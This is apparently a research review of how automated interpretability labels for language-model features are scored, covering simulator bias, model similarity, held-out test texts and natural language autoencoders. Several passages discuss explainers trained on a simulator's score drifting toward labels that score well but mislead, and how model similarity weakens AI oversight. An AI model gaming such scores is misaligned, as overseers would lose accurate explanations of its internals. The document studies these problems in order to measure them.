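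A comparison of scoring methods on 100 features points to the same conclusion. When Claude replaced Llama as the simulator, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the correlation with detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38, even though Llama had done the fuzzing and detection. If tendencies specific to Llama strongly influenced its scores, Llama's simulations should have agreed with its other scores better than Claude's did. The sample is small enough that the differences could be due to chance, but Claude's greater skill at simulation appears to have mattered more than using the same model for both methods.

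Paulo and colleagues also varied the explainer and found that labels by Claude didn't score much higher than labels by Llama. Both scored about as well as human-written labels. The researchers had developed their prompts with Llama, so they add that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Larger explainers produced better labels, and smaller scorers gave lower scores even on detection and fuzzing.

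Assuming Llama was the scorer here, as in their usual setup, these tests cover three of the four cells of a two-family design for detection and fuzzing: Llama scoring its own labels, Claude scoring Llama's, and Llama scoring Claude's. The three scores are roughly equal, so an additive model, with no interaction between explainer and scorer, predicts about the same score for the missing cell, Claude scoring its own labels. A clearly higher score there would suggest an advantage from matching explainer and scorer. This test would be small compared with the rest of the study.

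OpenAI's tests of simulator size are harder to interpret. Bills and colleagues tried simulators of different sizes, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, larger ones simulated better but stayed below human performance. A larger simulator interprets labels better, but it is also more similar to GPT-4, which wrote most of the labels, and the largest simulator was GPT-4 itself. The tests therefore can't show whether skill or similarity caused the improvement. The comparison with people is more informative, because they interpreted the labels better than GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 had written most of them.

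In all of these comparisons, the simulator's ability has a visible effect on scores, but its model family does not. A researcher who replaces a matched simulator with a stronger one from a different family should therefore expect scores to rise, and could wrongly conclude that the original scores had no bias. A weaker replacement will probably lower the scores, and it would be equally wrong to attribute the whole drop to the removal of bias.

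### How independent is another model?

The crossed experiment can't detect priors that all the models share, so it is less useful if models from different companies have similar priors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by comparing models' mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

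$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

For multiple-choice questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options (the published formula averages the last factor over questions with different numbers of options). The first part covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers picking the same wrong answer by luck.

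Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected from accuracy alone, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study language models as judges. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, and asked a set of models each question twice, once as multiple choice and once with a free answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judge models marked the free answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

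Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Part of this was deserved, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The pattern also held between models from different families, so excluding models from the judge's own family doesn't remove it.

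These correlations can't serve as estimates for simulation scoring, because a shared mistake affects the score differently in the two tasks. A judge without an answer key will accept another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so a shared mistake raises the score directly. Simulation scoring compares the simulator's predictions with the subject model's activations, so a shared mistake lowers the score unless the texts fail to test for it.

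The finding on capability is easier to apply to explainers and simulators. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on a second collection of reasoning tasks. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, the kind usually used to write and read labels. An early check suggested that using a different network architecture might not be enough to make the mistakes more varied.

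The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish that models also increasingly agree on what a label such as "legal terms" means. It is consistent with the agreement of about 85% that Poché and colleagues found between simulators from three companies. If the trend extends to labels, the strongest available simulators would also be the least independent of the explainer.

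Using several simulators at once would help only as far as their errors differ. If $n$ simulators have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of those errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the predictions of five simulators with equal error variance would reduce that variance to 20% of the original if their errors were uncorrelated ($\rho=0$). With $\rho=0.6$, it would only fall to 68%, and adding more simulators could not bring it below 60%. Researchers could measure $\rho$ by giving several simulators the same labels and correlating their errors token by token. Some of that correlation would come from faults in the labels, which mislead every simulator, so the measurement should include features whose correct label is known.

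In the crossed experiment, researchers could also replace $m_{ij}$, the yes-or-no indicator of whether two models belong to the same family, with a similarity measure such as $\kappa_p$ and test whether scores rise with similarity. This would capture differences among mixed pairs, and it would be a better test if, say, a Qwen model had learned partly from text written by GPT-4.

A useful simulator can also differ only so much from the explainer, because it needs some of the same expectations to interpret even a good label such as "names of months". Some of the skill term in the additive model is therefore shared prior, and changing the simulator can't separate that part from actual skill.

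### People as readers

People don't share a model's architecture, tokenizer or training procedure, so in that sense they are the most independent readers available. They may still share a model's expectations about words, because models learned those expectations from people's writing.

Human ratings generally support the scores. OpenAI had contractors write labels and take part in scoring experiments, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the labels with higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues collected ratings for 81 labels on about 700 short texts, with at least five texts per label. Raters chose one of four options, ranging from the label having nothing to do with the text to the label describing the active tokens. The rank correlation between a label's average rating and its score was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

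These human ratings penalize labels written in a code that only machines can read, but they are poor at detecting labels that are too broad, because raters see mainly activating texts. A rater who sees "don't stop" with "stop" marked as active, beside the label "the word 'stop'", has every reason to give it the top rating, since nothing in that text shows that the neuron ignores "stop" elsewhere. Raters can judge whether a label covers the activating texts (recall), but they have little chance to notice that it also covers texts where the neuron is inactive (poor precision).

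People could also simulate activations, as another family in the crossed experiment. If their scores fell much more than their general skill predicts when they moved from human-written labels to GPT-4's, GPT-4's labels would depend on something that people don't share. If their scores didn't fall, the conventions in the labels would be ordinary human ones. The second result seems more likely, because labels written by Llama, Claude and humans scored about the same in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Even then, the ordinary reading of a label might not match the feature.

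A more radical option is to do without a simulator model. Atkinson and Feucht quote a suggestion by Huang and colleagues that explanations might be better written in an established formal language, such as a programming language, than in English. A computer would then generate the predictions by running the explanation, so no simulator could make up for a vague label by guessing correctly. The explainer would still choose what to write, so the program could be too broad, just as an English label can.

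## Do held-out contexts reduce the bias?

Most pipelines test a label on texts that the explainer was not shown, which guards against labels that fit only the excerpts in its prompt. Held-out texts reduce the effect of shared expectations only if they include places where the expected label does not match the feature's real trigger, and texts chosen in the usual way contain few such places.

### What each kind of text can expose

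Suppose a feature fires on the name of a month only when it is next to a day number, as in "3 March", and the explainer labels it "names of months". Further top excerpts will contain phrases like "12 April" and "June 7", and the label will correctly predict activity on all of them. Random text may include phrases like "March was cold", where the label wrongly predicts activity, but their frequency depends on the corpus. A researcher who suspects the narrower trigger can test for it by running the subject model on "March was cold".

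| Scored texts | Errors they can expose | Errors they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Further top excerpts | Labels that fit only the excerpts the explainer saw | Labels that are too broad; behaviour at weak activations |
| Random text, or text from another corpus | False predictions and missed triggers that are common in that text | Errors on anything rare in that text |
| Texts built to separate a label from its rivals | The difference between those particular labels | Errors that no proposed rival would reveal |

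Top excerpts are a fair test only if the explainer hasn't already seen them. Chen found that delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, resets to the same random seed when it draws texts for the explainer and the scorer. As a result, 10 of each feature's 50 test examples had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. The effect on scores is probably modest. If a label is right on all 10 familiar texts and on 80% of the other 40, its accuracy is 84% instead of 80%. But the overlap favours explainers that copy words from their excerpts, which could distort a comparison between explainers.

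Van der Ben and colleagues may also have scored labels on texts that the explainer had already seen. They describe the scored texts as held out, but according to their appendix, the explainer normally received the ten highest-activating texts and detection used the ten highest-activating texts as positive examples. These were the same texts unless the researchers drew them from separate pools.

Top excerpts are also poor evidence about weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues scored labels on 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and on 100 non-activating texts. Labels written from top excerpts were better at rejecting non-activating texts than labels written from a wider sample, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Testing only on the strongest texts would have hidden this drop. Labels written from the whole range, by contrast,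 were sometimes too broad to mean much.

Sampling across activation levels helps expose labels that are too narrow, but it can't expose labels that are too broad, because every sampled text activates the feature. A missed weak activation isn't always a fault in the label, since EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent.

Random text can reveal both kinds of error, but it may take a large sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample will probably contain neither. If mentions of Socrates activate the feature more strongly, all the top excerpts will be about Socrates, and a label that omits Los Angeles can get a perfect score on them.

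The natural windows on which Chen retested simulators have the same limitation, because they weren't designed to separate a label from its rivals.

### Testing sentences written from the label

In the best-known direct test, Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each neuron.

The researchers used one set to find false predictions of activity and the other to find triggers that the label did not cover. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero on any token of the word or phrase.

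On average, precision was 0.64, which means that a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label. Recall was 0.50, so the label covered only half of the phrases on which the neuron fired. The F1 score combines the two as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

and averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00. GPT-4's labels were therefore informative, but far less accurate than simulation scores of 0.8 or more would suggest.

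Recall was low partly because the test was strict. OpenAI had said that a high score meant a label accounted for a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. The precision of 0.64 is harder to explain this way, because even slight activation counted as a success.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation, so this result doesn't make the score worthless. Within that range, a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than a score of 0.85. Huang and colleagues didn't test low-scoring labels, so their result doesn't show whether a score of 0.85 is a better sign than a score of 0.2.

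Their example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" shows how a label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts in OpenAI's scoring set will all contain "2000". If a share $p$ of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p .$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the test sample has a 0.5% chance of containing it. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. A sample would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including "2001" even once. A test that samples phrases from the label will contain "2001" about half the time, and the label's precision will be close to 0.50.

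### What the errors were

Some of the errors look like an explainer choosing the most familiar label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" often failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". A label such as "certain names after 'on'" would fit better, but few people would think of it after reading excerpts with "on Wednesday" and "on Friday".

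Another label was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues took sentences with words such as "minor" and "negligible" and replaced each word with its opposite, so that "a minor turning point" became "a major turning point". The neuron activated about as strongly as before. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, but the label mentions only small changes. The researchers checked 100 labels with missed triggers and found at least six that involved opposites, including a label about "below" for a neuron that also fired on "above".

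Most of the missed triggers had no clear connection with the label, but they often formed a coherent group. This suggests that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and that the explainer described only one of them. A person who saw only the strongest excerpts would make the same error, so shared expectations aren't needed to explain it.

Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The gap could arise because explainers tend to extend labels about meaning to cases where the neuron doesn't activate, or because labels about form are less ambiguous and so easier to test.

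### A language model wrote the sentences

GPT-3.5 chose the phrases that fitted each label, so the test depended partly on how it understood the label. For a label about appreciation, importance or overlooking, its list began with "grateful" and "thankful" and included "crucial" twice. Twenty typical examples also leave the less typical members of a category untested. If a neuron fires on most common colour words but not on rare ones, a list of common colours will make the label "color-related words" look more precise than it is.

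An explainer with similar expectations is most likely to be right about the typical examples, so this effect should raise the measured precision. The researchers also removed ambiguous sentences from both sets, which should raise it too. Invented sentences can lower it if the neuron fires only in a context that GPT-3.5 didn't supply. A neuron for years in football results might not fire on a year in a sentence about a wedding, although the label "years" would then be too broad and deserve the lower precision.

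GPT-3.5 had less influence on recall, because it only sorted activating text that came from the corpus. A sentence that GPT-3.5 wrote to illustrate a label could still show that the label was wrong.

### The intervention test

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons with a given label carry the information the label mentions. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should answer 2001.

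They did this for groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, locations and a few other common concepts. On most tasks, neurons selected by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Only the labels for numbers did better than chance. Neurons selected for firing only on the relevant words in the test prompts had much larger effects.

That last group had an advantage, since the researchers used the test inputs to select it. Still, it shows that neurons that track the right words do affect the answers, and that GPT-4's labels weren't a good way to find them. This doesn't prove that each label was wrong, because the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. Even a perfectly labelled neuron might have failed the test by itself.

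### Separating noise from bias

A label may score lower on new texts because the original test was biased in its favor or because its original score was lucky. Huang and colleagues tested only top-scoring labels, and some of those must have scored well because of luck with the excerpts. Those labels would score lower on any new set, even one with the same bias.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the choice of texts. In one experiment, they repeated the labelling and scoring five times, each time with ten texts drawn at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly. In another, they used texts from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. The rewording test described earlier kept the texts fixed. A stability coefficient near 0 means that a single feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features.

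| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Simulation scores thus depended heavily on the texts and only slightly on the wording. Detection was also unstable across draws, with coefficients of 0.18 and 0.07. One feature of Pythia-160M got nearly the same label in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The labels changed too little to explain that range, so the scored texts must account for most of it.

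Some of this variation must come from something that shifted the scores of all the features in a draw together, perhaps a shared random seed. Across about 240 features of Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With that many features, independent random draws should give averages within a few hundredths of one another. The published figures imply that removing this common shift would raise the coefficient only to about 0.1, so the ranking of features would still be very unstable. The ten top-scoring features in one draw also overlapped with those in another no more than chance would predict.

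A simple model shows why stability and bias are different questions. Write the score of feature $f$ in draw $d$ as

$$r_{fd}=q_f+b_f+e_{fd}.$$

Here $q_f$ is the score the label would get on a test with enough separating contexts, $b_f$ is how much its score rises or falls because the usual texts lack those contexts, and $e_{fd}$ is the random error from draw $d$. Averaging over $D$ independent draws divides the variance of the random error by $D$ but doesn't change $b_f$. For example, if $e_{fd}$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging nine draws reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.1, but a label that gains 0.2 from biased texts still gains 0.2.

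A score can be the same across different sets of texts and still be wrong. The label "the word 'stop'" scores 1.00 on every set that lacks a plain "stop". A reworded label describes the same expected concept, so it gets the same inflated score on the same texts.

The low coefficients make bias harder to measure, but they aren't evidence of it. Starting from a coefficient of 0.1, a researcher would need to average about 27 draws per feature to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good.

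Scoring the same high-scoring labels twice more could separate the two effects. The first rescoring, on new top and random excerpts, would show how much of the original score was luck. The second, with separating contexts added to those excerpts, would show how much of the remainder came from the choice of texts. Huang and colleagues compared the original scores directly with their own test, which also used a different measure, so their results combine both effects.

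### When the corpus changes what a feature seems to mean

Drawing more texts from one corpus can't correct a label that is right only in that corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in a language model from 2018. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

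The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Any one collection would have supported a confident label, and further top excerpts from the same collection would have confirmed it. Two human annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether they were seeing top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also both saw one in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions in the network, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

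Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, where nearby sentences tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction will then often be close together and have something in common. Some patterns held across a whole collection but didn't extend to others. For 27% of the word and neuron pairs they checked in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. The same was true of 23% of pairs in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both.

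The problem is probably less severe for SAE features. The BERT neurons activated to some degree on every sentence, so even a collection without the real trigger had top-activating sentences for an annotator to interpret. An SAE feature would probably not activate at all on a collection that lacks its trigger.

This also makes a low score on a new corpus hard to interpret. A feature for Python import statements may never fire on Wikipedia, in which case its label will get no useful score there even though it is correct. Paulo and colleagues report that in one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, but only about 1% never fired on the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data.

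Van der Ben and colleagues make the same point about their own low coefficients across corpora. They add that specialised features can't be the whole explanation, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which they regard as two collections of general web text. The Pile also includes code and scientific papers, though, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Their pipeline also wrote new labels for each corpus, so the label and the test both changed.

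Keeping the label fixed and examining individual errors is more informative. If the label predicts activity on the new text but the feature is inactive, the label is too broad or leaves out a necessary context. If the feature fires where the label predicts no activity, the label omits a trigger. For example, neuron 221 would fire on dates, which a label about songs would not predict. Text where the label predicts no activity and the feature is inactive barely tests the label.

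### Building texts that separate rival labels

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers revised some labels using invented counterexamples, and more recent systems make this the main part of the process. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-5 reads ten top excerpts and proposes four labels. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the activation in the subject model. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text.

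One feature of Qwen3-4b had a Neuronpedia label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature did not activate on test sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the revised label covered only "can't". For another feature, with a label about synchronisation in computer programs, the system tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, which ruled out the possibility that it responds to the word "lock" in general.

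Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets, so the difference comes from the testing, not from a better explainer. They measured how often new text written from a label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activations on held-out text. Averaged over the published results, the first measure rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with theirs, and the second rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

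The ordinary held-out test therefore showed much less of the improvement. A label that wrongly includes "won't" loses little on held-out text with few such words, but fails when a model writes a sentence around one. However, the comparison is biased towards the new labels, because the system had kept labels when GPT-5's sentences activated the feature, and the first measure rewards nearly the same thing.

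*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features whose ordinary labels missed the trigger. Neuronpedia labeled one as third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that label didn't activate it. The feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, so the label named a familiar category that includes the real trigger. Texts written from a label about web development also failed to activate the other feature, which turned out to concern the programming language Dart. Both examples were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own method, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

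Measuring the activation on ordinary sentences with third-person verbs was enough to show that the first label was wrong, without anyone having to think of film titles. When a label is too broad, a test writer with the same priors as the explainer can still refute it, because the result depends on the subject model's activations. Finding the right label afterwards is harder, and may take several rounds or a search for text that activates the feature.

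Labels that are too narrow can pass this test. If a feature fires on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", every sentence written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'" will activate it. EleutherAI describes a related problem with scoring labels by the number of activating sentences a model can write from them. Given the broad label "the word 'stop'", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop". These wouldn't show that the feature also fires after "won't", or that it doesn't fire on "stop" without either word before it. Searching a corpus for other text that activates the feature, as Huang and colleagues did, is a better way to find triggers the label leaves out.

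Texts that distinguish between rival labels can also come from a source other than the label being tested. EleutherAI tried texts that activate similar features, meaning features whose directions in the SAE are close to the target's. If the target feature fires on "stop" after "don't" and a neighbouring one fires on "stop" in "bus stop", the neighbour's top excerpts are difficult negative examples for the broad label "the word 'stop'". Random negatives are rarely as close. This method selects texts based on what the SAE has learned instead of what a language model expects, but it still misses rival labels that no neighbouring feature represents.

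Similar features often fire on the same text, which complicates the method. A neighbour's excerpt counts as a negative example only if the target feature doesn't fire on it, so the researcher has to check the target's activation there too. EleutherAI's version didn't fully account for this, and the group put those results in an appendix.

Another option is to make small edits to activating texts. EleutherAI suggests replacing an activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, to see whether the label is precise enough to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues made this kind of edit when they swapped "minor" for "major", and it exposed a trigger the label didn't cover. Similarly, a feature that activates on "don't stop" could be tested on "please stop" and "don't go" to see whether it needs both words. Good edits may be hard to produce automatically. EleutherAI noted in 2024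 that language models weren't reliable at writing texts that almost contain a concept. A label and its closest rivals are most likely to give different predictions on such texts.

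## What happens when the explainer is trained on the simulator's score?

In most of the pipelines described so far, the explainer gets no feedback on how its labels scored. If researchers train it on the score, it gradually shifts toward labels that help the simulator predict well. Some of these changes are harmless. If the simulator predicts better from a list of quoted words than from a full sentence, the explainer will write more lists. But if the simulator treats "technical terms" as a cue for brackets and semicolons, the explainer will write "technical terms" for features that fire on punctuation, and the label will score well while misleading anyone else who reads it.

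### Transluce's trained simulator

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce used a simulator's scores to train an explainer. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two rounds to predict activations from labels. The first round used labels picked at random from an explainer's candidates, and the second used the labels the first-round simulator had scored highest. They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and trained it to produce the top-scoring one. They estimate that the untrained explainer would need about 150 attempts to match what the trained one achieved in 50.

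Both models therefore learned from labels that a simulator had already scored highly. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns that people can't interpret, and so give higher scores to labels that people find less clear.

One test used two simulators to score a trained explainer's labels and a human expert's labels for 100 neurons. The tuned simulator gave the explainer's labels an average of 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. An untuned simulator, Llama-3.1-70B, gave them 0.38 and 0.34. Both averages fell by almost 40%, but the explainer's labels still scored about 10% higher than the expert's, so their lead probably didn't depend on quirks of the tuned simulator. However, the expert could also see the tuned simulator's scores and revise labels to raise them, so both sets of labels had adapted to it somewhat. Labels by someone who had never seen the scores would have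 made a better comparison.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which go further by training the model that writes the explanation together with the model that reads it. The first model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone.

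The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives the activation vector where a word's vector would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a learned linear step that produces the output vector.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Then they trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its answers, and the descriptions the verbalizer learned from them, could only reflect a capable reader's prior about what the model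 would be representing.

Joint training then minimises the average squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ a description sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\bigl[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\bigr].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

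Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A simulator predicts one feature's activation at many tokens, whereas the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds thousands of numbers at a single token. A feature label can lose points at any token where it leads the simulator to predict activity wrongly. The NLA's loss includes no such cases, because it compares each reconstruction only with its own target. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that training therefore never requires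 a description to rule anything out.

### Starting from irrelevant or false descriptions

If reconstruction favours true descriptions, joint training should correct a bad start. In 2026, researchers tested this by retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with altered versions of Claude's answers.

In one run, the researchers ended every answer with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Joint training removed it completely in under 100 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into its answers, the share of descriptions mentioning it fell to 9% within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200.

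In another run, Claude was told to make every statement false but related to the text. The resulting NLA had an FVE of only 0.33 after the warm start, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. By the end of joint training it reached 0.68, and the normal one reached 0.70. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, up from 0.08% before joint training. In the normal NLA, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training. The two NLAs therefore ended with nearly the same FVE, even though the normal one's claims were about ten times as likely to be true.

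The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a description needs only a little true information for the reconstruction to work. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the last of a description's three paragraphs is about the text's final token. According to earlier work, removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. An NLA trained on the last paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

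The other explanation is that the false claims depend on the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. Given a text about a Latin American textile craft, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. If Claude tends to invent that kind of origin for crafts, the claim helps the reconstructor infer that the text is about a craft.

The last-paragraph result directly supports the first explanation, but nobody has yet tested the second. One test would be to delete the last paragraph from the false-start NLA's descriptions and measure how much its own reconstructor can still recover. If the reconstructor still did well, the false claims would be carrying information.

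These runs used a fairly small model and 20,000 documents, and larger NLAs make fewer false claims. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes and 24% of those about details. That NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than in either Qwen run, so a higher FVE doesn't imply more accurate descriptions across models either.

Researchers disagree about whether joint training itself makes descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues reran the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported by the source text.

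During joint training, the descriptions became more useful to an outside reader even as more of their claims lacked support. Lek and colleagues gave the descriptions to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that had no part in the training, and asked it questions about the hidden source text. As a control, they used the description of a closely related text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". After the warm start, DeepSeek typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the correct description as with the control. A few hundred steps of joint training raised this to between three and eleven times.

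The loss can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. Since all the vectors have length 1, the lowest expected error for a given description is $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four directions, so the description does not lower the expected error. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with a richer reward that counts such information. These NLAs kept much of the gain in usefulness, and their unsupported claims increased less.

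### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from information that identifies it, even if that information doesn't explain what the activation does in the model.

Their example is a description with two clauses. The first says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough to locate the activation, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing the second clause with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the score only as much as the new words move the rebuilt vector. A false clause that leads to nearly the same vector will score as well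 as a true one.

Feature labels can have a similar gap, but Šekrst and Geld address what reconstruction can establish in principle, not how often false clauses go unpenalised.

Denamganaï measured something close to this on one of the released NLAs, based on Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor served as the reader, and a description won if the reconstructor turned it into a vector closer to the true activation. The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons with versions of itself that had one claim altered, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

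That experiment treated the original description as true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The 60.2% therefore shows that changing a single claim hardly affects the score, but it is a poor measure of how well the reconstructor recognises truth. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, and not claims about the model's own reasoning, which concern Šekrst and Geld most.

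### Anthropic's evidence from edits and audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't rely on reconstruction alone. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$, to the model's real activation:

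$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

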